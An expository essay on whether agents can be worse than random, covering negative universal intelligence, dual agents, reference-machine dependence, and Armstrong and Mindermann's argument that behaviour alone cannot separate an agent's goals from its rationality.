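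The test also counts correct predictions rather than profit. A trader can be right on most days and still lose money if prices move more on the days she is wrong. The researchers call random trading a "costless alternative" to paying for advice, but a coin-tosser changes her prediction about every second day. If she traded each time at a cost of 0.2%, she would lose about 22% a year in costs alone. Buying and holding the whole index would avoid nearly all of that cost, but the experiment doesn't include this strategy.

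### Can anyone profit from a loser?

In March 2023 Tuttle Capital Management launched a fund to bet against the stock picks of Jim Cramer, a television presenter. People had joked online for years that doing the opposite of what he recommended would make them rich. The fund lost money while the American stock market was rising, and it closed in early 2024.

This doesn't mean that Cramer's picks were good. Suppose the market rises 10% in a year and someone's picks rise only 7%. The picks are worse than average, but a person who only bets against them loses 7%. To profit from the bad advice, she would have to buy the whole market while betting against the picks. She would then gain 3% before costs, and the costs of holding both positions could easily use that up. A single fund that lasted less than a year is also too little evidence to tell bad advice from bad luck.

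We can find out whether a loss is useful to anyone else by comparing the loser with a random agent who faces the same opponents, costs and market. The person who trades at random and loses 39% a year does no worse than that agent, so an outsider can learn from his losses only that trading is expensive. The same comparison shows that the active day traders in Taiwan had good judgement, and that those with past losses had bad judgement that continued into the next year. An outsider could profit from the second group's mistakes, but only with much lower trading costs than theirs.

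Chess moves are harder to reverse than trades, just as answers on a four-option test are harder to reverse than true/false ones. A position often has about thirty legal moves, and when worstfish plays one, an observer learns only that the other twenty-nine are probably better. But someone who could read the scores worstfish gives to every move could pick the one that is worst for the opponent instead of the one that is best for the opponent. That would turn the worst player in the tournament into one about as strong as Stockfish at its weakest setting.

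## Can intelligence be negative?

We might describe worstfish's ability as the negative of its chess engine's. Elo ratings can't express this, because their zero point is arbitrary. Alexander and Hutter built a scale with a meaningful zero in 2021. They took Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, in which environments can only reward agents, and let the environments punish them as well.

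### Adding up every environment

Legg and Hutter call their measure *universal intelligence*. It starts with one agent in one environment. The environment gives the agent rewards that are never negative and never total more than 1. The agent or the environment may act partly at random, so the agent's result is its expected total reward, an average over everything that could happen.

An intelligent agent should do well in many environments, so Legg and Hutter include every one that a computer program could produce within this limit on rewards. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight. The weight depends on the environment's complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The weight is 2^(−K), so every extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight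 of about one in a million. The agent's score is then

universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × expected total reward

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Suppose people taking an intelligence test have to say which number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives these four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. But the examiner will accept only 10, because "add 2 each time" is a simpler rule. With Legg and Hutter's weights, an agent that expects simple patterns does well on average.

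Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, which is just one fairly complex environment. A program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. The highest scorer is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives each the same weight as the measure does, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher weighted average. No computer could run AIXI or calculate any agent's exact score, because no program can calculate K for every environment.

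Legg and Hutter write that an agent that acts at random has the lowest intelligence, at least "among those that are not actively trying to perform badly".

An agent can do worse than random without trying to, as the alphabetical chess program did. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment rewards the agent whenever it goes up after going down, or down after going up. A random agent collects half of the possible reward on average, while an agent that always goes up gets nothing, even though it isn't trying to do badly. That agent may also beat the random agent in other environments, so this example doesn't show which has the higher total score across all environments.

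In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) give the lowest score to AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that plans as carefully as AIXI but picks the action with the lowest expected reward. They point out that a very low score is as hard to get as a very high one, since replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises rewards into one that maximises them. Even the twin sister scores slightly above 0, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. The original measure therefore gives agents that are very good at failing small positive scores, like those of any other weak agent.

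### Dual agents and dual environments

Alexander and Hutter let each reward range from −1 to 1, where a negative reward is a punishment. They argue that if intelligence is the ability to collect large rewards on average across many environments, then an agent that collects large punishments should have negative intelligence. They include only environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. This excludes, for example, an environment whose rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever, because the running total never settles.

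Every agent then has a *dual agent*, which acts as the original would if every reward were a punishment of the same size and every punishment a reward. If h is the history so far and h* is the same history with the sign of every reward reversed, then

probability that the dual takes action a after h = probability that the original takes action a after h*

Environments have duals too. After history h, the *dual environment* responds as the original environment would after h*, but with the sign of the reward reversed. Taking the dual twice gives back the original agent or environment.

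Alexander and Hutter prove that a dual agent in a dual environment earns exactly the opposite of what the original agent earns in the original environment:

expected total (dual agent, dual environment) = −expected total (agent, environment)

To see why, imagine the original agent and environment playing one game and their duals playing another. Suppose that so far both games have had the same observations and actions but opposite rewards. The dual agent reverses the signs of the rewards in its history, which gives it the original agent's history, so it chooses each action with the same probability as the original. The dual environment does the same, so it produces each observation with the same probability as the original, but with the opposite reward. Both games start with empty histories, so this argument applies from the first move onward. Every possible history in one game is therefore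 as likely as the same history with opposite rewards in the other, and every possible total reward in one is as likely as its opposite in the other.

### A machine that treats rewards and punishments alike

This result covers one environment at a time. To extend it to the whole measure, Alexander and Hutter need each environment to have the same weight as its dual. An environment's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. The *reference machine* is the computer that defines this language. On an ordinary reference machine, an environment might need a shorter program than its dual.

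Alexander and Hutter fix this by taking an existing language and requiring every program to begin with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the rest of the program runs as usual. After NEG, the machine reverses the signs of the rewards in the history, runs the rest of the program, and reverses the sign of the resulting reward. Changing the keyword turns a program for any environment into a program for its dual, so the two programs have the same length. Alexander and Hutter call such a machine symmetric.

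Suppose an agent's expected total is x in some environment and y in that environment's dual. By the result about duals, the dual agent's expected total is −y in the first environment and −x in the second. Both environments have the same weight w, so together they add w(x + y) to the agent's score and −w(x + y) to its dual's. This holds for every such pair, so on a symmetric machine a dual agent's score is the negative of the original's.

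An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way when we reverse them, so it is its own dual. Its score equals its own negative, so it must be 0. Any reward the agent gains by luck in one environment is offset by an equal loss in the dual environment, where the rewards are reversed.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's balanced environments guarantee an average reward of 0 only for the random agent. Their robot that always presses the first button averages +1/2. It averages −1/2 in the dual environment, which punishes it for finding the white ball and rewards it for finding the black one. If both environments have equal weight, the robot scores 0.

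### Two rounds in two environments

In a small example, an agent chooses left or right in each of two rounds. In the first environment, left gives a reward of 0.5 and right gives −0.5. The second environment reverses the signs, so each is the other's dual. We give them equal weight.

The learner starts by going left. It repeats its choice after a reward and switches after a punishment. Its dual also starts by going left, but switches after a reward and repeats its choice after a punishment. We can compare them with three other agents. One always goes left, one chooses at random in each round, and one tosses a coin before the first round and acts as the learner on heads and as the dual on tails.

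| Agent | Total when left pays | Total when right pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learner's dual | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Always left | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Random in each round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss at the start | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

No agent can do better than the learner on average. An agent has no information about which way to go in the first round, so its first choice earns 0 on average, and it can earn at most 0.5 in the second. For the same reason, no agent can do worse on average than the learner's dual. If there were ten rounds with payments of 0.1 and −0.1, the first choice would matter less, and the learner and its dual would earn 0.9 and −0.9 on average.

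The learner's dual scores badly because it responds to rewards in the wrong way, not because its actions are wrong in themselves. Simply swapping the learner's actions doesn't produce its dual. If we swap the words "left" and "right" throughout the learner's instructions, it starts with right, but it still repeats an action after a reward and switches after a punishment, so it still averages 0.5.

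The dual needs the same information as the learner. After one payment, both agents can tell which environment they are in. The learner then always makes the right choice and its dual the wrong one.

### Should we keep the minus sign?

The dual in the example has as much information as the learner and uses it just as consistently. This is a reason to measure intelligence by the *absolute value* of the score, which would give both agents 0.5. Alexander and Hutter say that if functions could have desires, we might give an agent with a negative score the benefit of the doubt and assume that it wants to be punished. They note that the absolute value fits better with the orthogonality thesis, which allows an intelligent agent to have almost any goal. They call the two scores equally valid measures of different things. The signed score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently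 an agent can push its rewards to one extreme or the other.

They argue informally that an agent's dual, which applies the same ingenuity to finding punishments, should have the negative of the agent's score. Suppose an agent's score isn't 0. They find it natural that its dual should then have a different score, because it would be strange if the two earned the same rewards on average. Now take an agent that tosses a coin at the start, then acts as the original if it lands heads and as the dual if it lands tails. Swapping the meanings of heads and tails turns this agent into its own dual. But the swap makes no real difference, so the coin-tossing agent and its dual should have the same score, which has to be 0 because an agent with any other score should differ from its dual. The coin-tossing agent's score is also the average of the original's and the dual's, so one of these must be the negative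 of the other.

This argument is good if we are measuring performance, but it won't persuade anyone who prefers the absolute value. They think an agent and its dual are equally intelligent, so they reject the first step.

Another objection is that the sign could just be a matter of units. We could subtract 1 from every reward in Legg and Hutter's measure, and then most scores would be negative without any agent becoming less intelligent. Alexander and Hutter explain that subtracting 1 is very different from reversing the rewards' signs. If an agent knows the environment and can't leave it, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change what it should do, while reversing the signs usually does. If it can leave, subtracting 1 matters too. A gambler should never walk away from a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1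 and 0.

On the symmetric scale, an agent scores 0 if rewards make no difference to its behaviour. A negative score therefore means that the agent would have done better by ignoring its rewards. This is a fact about the agent's behaviour and doesn't depend on the units.

Whether to call the agent stupid is a separate question. Alexander and Hutter describe the dual as acting the way the original would if it confused rewards with punishments. They also suggest that an agent with a negative score might want punishment. An engineer who accidentally reversed a learner's reward signal would produce the same behaviour. All three explanations fit the dual in the two-round game, and its score is the same under each. Using the absolute value credits the agent with a goal it may not have, while using the signed score assumes that every agent's goal is to get rewards.

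### What can a score of 0 hide?

The agent that tosses a coin at the start and the random agent both score 0, but only the first can use a reward. Taking the absolute value doesn't help, because both would still score 0. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that an agent that picks among several policies at random gets the weighted average of their scores on any measure that averages performance. An equal mixture of any agent and its dual therefore scores 0 on a symmetric machine.

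We might fix this by taking the absolute value in each environment before averaging. In the two-round example, the agent that tosses a coin at the start would then get 0.5, the same as the learner and its dual. But the agent that always goes left would get 1, the highest score in the table, even though it learns nothing, because it earns either 1 or −1. We have to average first so that lucky and unlucky habits cancel out, but this also makes opposite skills cancel out.

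A tester can still find the hidden skill by watching what the agent does. In about half of its sessions, the agent that tosses a coin at the start repeats a choice that was rewarded and abandons one that wasn't. In the other sessions, it does the reverse. Over ten rounds, one of these patterns would be clear in every session, whereas the random agent would follow neither for long. The agent that always goes left would keep doing so whether or not it was rewarded.

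A skilled agent can also score 0 because it ignores rewards. Stockfish chooses its moves from the board position alone, so it plays the same way whether the environment rewards winning or losing. On a symmetric machine these two versions of chess have equal weight, so Stockfish's gains in one cancel its losses in the other. Worstfish, the worst player in Murphy's tournament, also ignores rewards, so it scores exactly 0 even on a measure that allows negative intelligence.

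A small change to the teacher's true/false test shows what a negative score requires. Suppose the teacher sets a test every week, returns the marks, and sometimes rewards wrong answers instead of right ones without telling anyone. A candidate who likes writing false statements will keep writing them whatever marks he gets. He gains from the switching as often as he loses, so he averages the same as a guesser. But a candidate who wants low marks will notice when wrong answers start earning points and begin giving correct ones. He will do worse than a guesser under both systems, except in the weeks before he notices a switch. In the first week, both candidates would hand in the same sheet of wrong answers as the reverser did.

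### How much depends on the machine?

All of these scores depend on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes the length of an environment's shortest program by at most the length of a translator between the two machines' languages. This difference hardly matters for many purposes, but the weights here are powers of 2, so a 20-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of about a million. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that we can choose a machine that makes any agent's intelligence depend almost entirely on how it does in a single environment.

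Leike and Hutter show how bad this can get for AIXI, which also uses a reference machine to decide which environments to expect. For any policy that a computer could follow, they build a reference machine that makes one environment very likely. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again if the agent deviates. AIXI will follow the policy unless it expects very little reward from doing so. It never finds out whether deviating would really end its rewards, because it would have to deviate to find out.

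Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, with a reward for each correct prediction, and the chosen policy gets only every third one right. AIXI will then be right a third of the time, while an agent that guesses at random will be right half the time. AIXI's goal is to collect rewards, and it reasons perfectly from its beliefs, but it reliably does worse than chance because it never tests its belief that departing from the policy would lose it later rewards. If its goal were only to get the next reward, that belief wouldn't affect it, and it would do well in this task.

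Leike and Hutter also keep AIXI fixed and change the machine that the measure is based on. They prove that one choice of machine puts AIXI close to the bottom of the scale, and another makes "do nothing" almost the most intelligent policy. They conclude that the measure is entirely subjective unless someone can say which machines are natural. Requiring the machine to have a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve this, because we would then have to choose the standard machine.

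Alexander and Hutter offer symmetry as one property a good machine should have. It helps with inert objects, since a rock that does nothing gets exactly 0 on every symmetric machine. But an agent's intelligence can still be positive on one symmetric machine and negative on another.

For example, suppose an environment gives the agent a reward of 0.01, and then lets it choose once between left, which gives 0.9, and right, which gives −0.9. In the dual environment, the agent starts with −0.01, and then left gives −0.9 and right gives 0.9. An agent that goes left after 0.01 and right after −0.01 gets a total of 0.91 in the first environment and 0.89 in the second. If these two environments have nearly all the weight, its average is about 0.9, which is as good as possible.

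On another symmetric machine, the environments with nearly all the weight have the payments for left and right swapped. The same agent earns −0.89 in one and −0.91 in the other, for an average of about −0.9, which is as bad as possible. It loses without trying to, because it acts as if a small reward means that left is the better choice, which is true in the earlier pair of environments and false in this one.

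Alexander and Hutter suggest that the dependence on a machine could be useful, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. Someone measuring intelligence at chess could choose a machine on which chess-like environments have the shortest programs. This is reasonable, but it means that any claim about negative intelligence has to specify the machine. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further and argues that complexity is a matter of interpretation, because it describes a thing's form rather than what the thing does. It proposes measuring intelligence by how few examples a system needs to generalise.

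### Can we work out the sign?

Knowing that an agent's score is negative would be useful because its owner could reverse the rewards before passing them on, and the agent would then do as well as its dual. So Alexander and Hutter ask whether a program could determine from a description of any agent whether its score is positive or negative.

A machine that isn't symmetric can give nearly all the weight to an environment where every agent gets a total reward of 1. Every agent's score is then positive, so the sign doesn't distinguish one agent from another.

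Alexander and Hutter also describe a symmetric machine on which no program can always find the sign of an agent's score, even if the program is allowed to fail whenever the score is exactly 0. The machine gives nearly all the weight to one environment and its dual. The environment gives the agent a reward of 0.01, then waits for it to submit a computer program. If the agent submits one, the environment gives it a reward of −0.51 and starts running the program. If the program ever stops, the agent gets a reward of 1.

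An agent could submit a certain program after a reward of 0.01 but submit nothing after a punishment of −0.01. In the original environment, its total is 0.01 − 0.51 + 1 = 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it runs forever. In the dual, it gets only the initial −0.01. The two totals add up to 0.49 if the program stops and −0.51 if it doesn't, so knowing the sign of the agent's score would be enough to know whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program, so no general method can find the sign for every such agent.

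The argument depends on the initial 0.01, because without it the agent couldn't tell the environment from its dual. It would have to act the same way in both, so if it submitted the program, its gains in one would cancel its losses in the other.

The result applies to a machine that Alexander and Hutter designed for this purpose. They leave open whether the sign is computable on any symmetric machine. The result doesn't rule out finding the sign for particular agents, such as the learner and its dual in the two-round game, or estimating it by running an agent in many environments.

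### A practical test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the theory into a test that people can run. Since nobody can list all environments or calculate their complexity, Legg and Veness generate programs at random in a simple language with eight basic symbols. Shorter programs come up more often, which gives simple environments more weight without the need to calculate K. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. In the remaining environments, each reward lies between −100 and 100, and the agent's score is its average reward across them.

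The first bit of every program determines whether to reverse the rewards, which is the same trick as the later POS and NEG keywords. Legg and Veness ran each program once with the bit off and once with it on. They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs:

| Agent | How it chooses | Place in the longest trials |
|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI | Builds a model of the environment and plans ahead, as an approximation of AIXI | 1 |
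| HLQ(λ) | Like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate | 2 |
| Q(λ) | A standard learning method, of which Q(0) is a simpler case | 3 |
| Q(0) | Learns from rewards which action is best after each observation | 4 |
| Freq | Usually picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignoring what it observes | 5 |
| Random | Picks every action with equal probability | 6 |

The random agent scored 0 because Legg and Veness designed the test to produce that result. The score shows that the test was working, but we learn nothing new about random agents from it. The order of the other five agents is better evidence for the measure, because the design didn't guarantee it. That order comes from trials of 100,000 rounds. In shorter trials the agents had less time to learn and scored lower, but only MC-AIXI changed its place, because it learned slowly at first.

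The order also stayed the same after several small changes to the machine, such as using more symbols or swapping the observation and the reward. Legg and Veness admit that this is only one kind of machine. But it was the first they tried, so the extreme cases that Leike and Hutter constructed may not be typical.

None of the six agents was designed to lose, so the experiment didn't test the negative half of the scale. Given the symmetry between agents and their duals, Freq's score should stay about the same size but turn negative if it usually picks the action with the worst average reward instead of the best.

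### Counting better outcomes

Yudkowsky proposed a different measure, *optimisation power*, which has no negative values. We rank all the possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, and see how far up the ranking the actual outcome is:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

Optimisation power is measured in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible outcomes, ranked without ties. If the agent gets the best one, only 1 outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, so its optimisation power is 10 bits. If it gets the worst one, all outcomes are at least as good, so its optimisation power is 0. If we reverse the ranking, the formerly worst outcome gives 10 bits and the formerly best gives 0. An outcome halfway down the ranking gives about 1 bit either way.

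We can apply this to the teacher's test, which has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers:

| Candidate | Bits if the goal is to get points | Bits if the goal is to avoid points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, 20 right | 20 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper, 10 right | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Reverser, 0 right | 0 | 20 |

If we reverse the ranking of outcomes, the expert and the reverser change places. The measure doesn't need negative scores, because an outcome that is terrible by one ranking is excellent by the other. But we have to know which ranking is the agent's own, and the measure doesn't help us find out. If we use the wrong one, an agent that got exactly what it wanted looks completely powerless.

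On this scale, an agent that picks one of the 1,024 outcomes at random scores about 1.4 bits on average, not zero, and gets all 10 bits about once in 1,024 attempts. An agent that reliably gets the worst outcome scores zero, only about 1.4 bits below the random agent, while one that reliably gets the best outcome scores about 8.6 bits above it. The scale therefore lacks the symmetry that Alexander and Hutter found between very good and very bad agents, unless we also consider the reversed ranking.

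The measure also gives an agent credit for outcomes it did nothing to bring about. Suppose we count blank answers as possible outcomes, so that each question has three possible responses, two of which earn nothing. Only 0.03% of all answer sheets then score 0 points. If the goal is to avoid points, the reverser's sheet is worth 11.7 bits, but so is a rock's blank sheet. To avoid calling the rock a powerful optimiser, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened anyway, not just with everything that was possible.

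### Separating competence from learning

Some of these problems come from measuring intelligence with a single number. McCane (2026) proposes two in *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*. An agent's *competence* is how well it performs compared with an ideal agent, or oracle. Its *learning efficiency* is how quickly its competence improves with experience.

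Comparing how often an agent is right at the start and in later rounds helps distinguish some agents that Alexander and Hutter's measure groups together. In the ten-round version of the left-or-right game, the learner and its dual both start at chance. The learner is right in every later round, while its dual is wrong in every later round and so gets worse with experience. An agent that chooses at random stays at chance throughout. An expert who already knew which environment she was in would be right from the beginning, so her competence wouldn't depend on responding to rewards.

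McCane also objects that Legg and Hutter's measure relies on rewards that somebody has to specify from outside. He proposes *intervention complexity*, a reward derived from the environment itself and a chosen resource, such as program length, running time or energy. A computer can calculate this reward fairly efficiently if the resource is the number of actions, but no computer can calculate it in general if the resource is program length and there is no oracle to consult.

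With a standard reward, the tester would know what to measure, but an agent could still want something else. Suppose the reverser takes the true/false test every week, knows the whole subject from the start and always writes the wrong answer. If correct answers earn the reward, his competence is the lowest possible and never improves. By both of McCane's numbers, he looks like someone who knows nothing and can't learn.

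## Can behaviour show whether an agent is failing or wants something else?

Scoring the reverser on his own goal would be fairer, but the tester would have to find out what that goal is. The reverser's answers depend both on what he wants and on how well he reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even someone who knew everything an agent would ever do could not separate what it wants from how well it reasons on the basis of behaviour alone.

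### Splitting a policy in two

Their paper is about *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program estimates a person's reward function from their actions. Most methods assume that the person chooses the best action, apart from random slips. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a program based on this assumption will treat those mistakes as preferences. For example, it might infer that a chess player who always falls into the same trap wants to fall into it.

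Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split a policy into two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The *planner* p is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill, false beliefs and biases:

policy = p(R)

A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if the planner turns that reward function into that policy. The observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every situation, and only has to choose among the compatible pairs.

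Suppose a robot always drives into the wall. Here are three compatible pairs:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for hitting the wall | Reward for turning away |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is rational and wants to hit the wall | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | −1 |
| It is perfectly anti-rational and hates hitting the wall | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 1 |
| It follows a fixed rule and wants nothing | Drives into the wall whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

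All three robots behave identically, but the first always succeeds, the second always fails and the third has no goal. A more ordinary explanation of this behaviour is that the robot wants to reach its charger but its map shows a doorway where there is a wall. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this pairing of a goal with a mistaken map *reasonable*, meaning that it agrees with human judgements about what is rational.

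### Any goal fits any behaviour

Their first result is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy. The robot might want to win at chess and have a planner that turns that goal into driving at walls. The trivialisation objection was that every behaviour perfectly maximises some made-up utility function. This result adds that every behaviour could also be a failed attempt at any goal.

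Suppose the robot either likes the wall or hates it, and can only hit it or turn away. There are then four possible planners: a rational one, an anti-rational one, one that always hits the wall and one that always turns away. Pairing each planner with each of the two reward functions gives eight pairs. The robot hits the wall in four of them, and it likes the wall in two of those four and hates it in the other two. If we thought all eight pairs equally likely before the crash, we should still think afterwards that the robot is as likely to like the wall as to hate it.

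This matters to someone who wants to help the robot, though it wouldn't to someone who only wants to predict it. A policy's *regret* is how much less it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Since any reward function might be the true one, the helper can't rule out regret this large.

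Suppose an engineer takes over the robot's steering for one decision, where one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns −1. If she picks an action herself and is wrong, her regret is 2, the largest possible. If she tosses a coin, her average reward is 0 whichever action is right, so her expected regret is 1, and no other method guarantees a lower one.

The general proof works in the same way. It uses the reward function with the largest gap, M, between the best policy and the worst. The helper's policy earns something in between. Its distance from the best policy is the helper's regret if this reward function is the true one, and its distance from the worst is the regret if the true one has all the signs reversed. The two add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. This is a worst-case bound, and it doesn't give the probability of a regret that large.

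### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the natural grounds for rejecting the robot that wants to win at chess, leads the observer to the wrong pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program, as Legg and Hutter do for environments.

No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy and takes only a few extra instructions. But some pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call these *degenerate*. One combines a planner that always produces the policy with a reward function that gives 0 for everything. Another has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. A third has a planner that picks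 the action with the lowest immediate reward, and a reward function that gives −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy is 1,000 bits long. Applying a planner to a reward function takes 10 bits, and turning the policy into a degenerate pair takes 20. Every compatible pair then needs at least 990 bits, and the degenerate pair needs at most 1,020. If the pair with the charger and the wrong map needs 1,300, and each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, an observer who relies on simplicity will give that pair almost no weight.

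The observer can't use simplicity to determine the sign of the goal either. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, much as a dual agent treats rewards as punishments. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The pair (−p, −R) needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as (p, R). If "it wants the charger but has a bad map" is a good explanation of the robot, then another explanation, in which it wants to stay away from the charger, is equally accurate and almost as short.

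Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that count running time as well as length. These don't remove the problem, because a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one very simple component.

These results assume a programming language that can express the basic steps briefly. In a contrived language, the reasonable pair could be the single symbol 0. The argument is incomplete even in ordinary languages, because Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that reasonable pairs are more complex than degenerate ones. Their reasons are informal. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a reasonable pair has to specify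 how much of each price is bias. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds.

In NIPS's reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer called an earlier version of this assumption strong and unjustified, but found the explanation convincing after Armstrong and Mindermann replied. The same reviewer pointed out that the regret theorem wasn't new and considered the result about simplicity the paper's main contribution.

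### Why doesn't more observation help?

Someone who has seen the robot only once can learn a lot by watching it again. If it turns away from a wooden wall, for example, they learn that it doesn't hit every wall. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the robot would do with wood, brick or foam. All the compatible pairs imply the same behaviour in each case, so no further test can distinguish them.

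Other kinds of uncertainty about rewards are less serious. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so we can't tell the two reward functions apart and don't need to. If we know that an agent always acts optimally, we can resolve the remaining uncertainty by watching it in enough different environments. We can't use that method on the robot, because we are trying to find out whether it acts optimally.

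Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, describes an agent whose whole program we know. It presses one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, and then it presses a second button instead. Pressing the switch again returns it to the first button. The agent may want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes with its wishes. It may want to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch may change what it wants, in which case it is rational all along. Armstrong compares these three possibilities to coercive brain surgery, release from annoying social obligations, and an operation that changes what gives someone pleasure.

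### What has to be added?

To choose between such readings, we need beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. We can't derive these beliefs from the agent's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions* and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

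Such an assumption changes the result of the count of eight pairs. Suppose that 90% of robots are rational, 1% are anti-rational, 4.5% always hit the wall and 4.5% always turn away, and that half of each type like the wall. If a robot then hits the wall, the probability that it likes the wall is 94.5% instead of 50%. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed percentages.

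A reader of Armstrong's essay objected that such assumptions are easy to find. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, which he thought was enough to reject any theory on which he wanted to be stabbed. Armstrong answered that particular reward functions are easy to rule out, but very many others remain. He thinks that by the time we have added enough information to exclude all the wrong ones, we will have written the right one by hand. The reader wasn't convinced, and nobody in the discussion had a full set of assumptions to test.

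Another suggestion was to assume that people are much better than random at getting what they want. A commenter asked what would happen if human actions, for reasons we don't yet understand, were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A program with this assumption might infer that people wanted the terrible future. The assumption is sensible for most agents, but someone who makes it can never discover a reliable failure, because whenever an agent does worse than random at one goal, the program will look for another goal at which it does better.

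### Does the argument prove too much?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, objected that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann combine a planner with a reward function. Physics has degenerate pairs too, such as a "law" that lists everything that ever happens and needs no initial conditions. Yet many people think that with enough data and computing power, a search for the simplest pair would find the true laws.

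Kokotajlo thinks the mistake is in the comparison of lengths. A degenerate pair contains the policy, so a program for the pair has to produce the policy. The shortest way to do this might be to write down the reasonable planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. In the earlier example, the pair with the charger and the wrong map might then take 990 bits instead of 1,300, and the degenerate pairs would be longer because they contain that pair. Someone searching for the shortest pair would then find the reasonable one first. Kokotajlo claims only that Armstrong and Mindermann haven't ruled this out, and he suspects that simplicity isn't enough.

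Armstrong replied that a reasonable pair contains more information than the policy. For example, it also implies that paying more for better chocolate is not a bias, while paying more because of one's social security number is. Unless there is a simple way to get this information from the policy, a program for the pair must be longer than one for the policy alone. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong has to prove, because if the shortest way to generate the policy is through the reasonable pair, the extra information adds no length. Kokotajlo seems to be right that the question is open, because nobody knows how human behaviour would compress.

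The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Kokotajlo argues that any theory has twisted versions that are slightly longer, so a search for simplicity will reach the plain version first. Ten extra bits would make a twisted version about a thousand times less likely. But this helps only if the true version is the plain one. Engineers write programs to maximise a reward or to minimise a penalty, and neither kind is longer. If the shortest program for the wall-hitting robot picks the action with the lowest number, that number could be a penalty the robot sensibly avoids or a reward it perversely refuses, and the program is the same length either way.

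A mistake of this kind also does more damage here than in physics. An engineer who gets the sign of the robot's goal wrong will help it towards the outcome it is trying to avoid, whereas a physicist who adds two minus signs that cancel out will still make the right predictions.

### Looking beyond behaviour

We can often look inside an agent as well as watch it. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice has three kings and two tens. Only a hand with the other two tens would beat her, but her opponent, Bob, has been betting as if he had that hand. Alice calls instead of folding.

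She may call because she wants Bob's money and thinks, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, so she calls because she has judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this game, but either would lead her to call.

If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. We could tell which version she was if we were sure that a variable named "chance of winning" stood for her chance of winning. This adds the assumption that we know what the agent's internal states represent, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a labelled program. The agent with two buttons shows that even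 a complete program can be interpreted in several ways.

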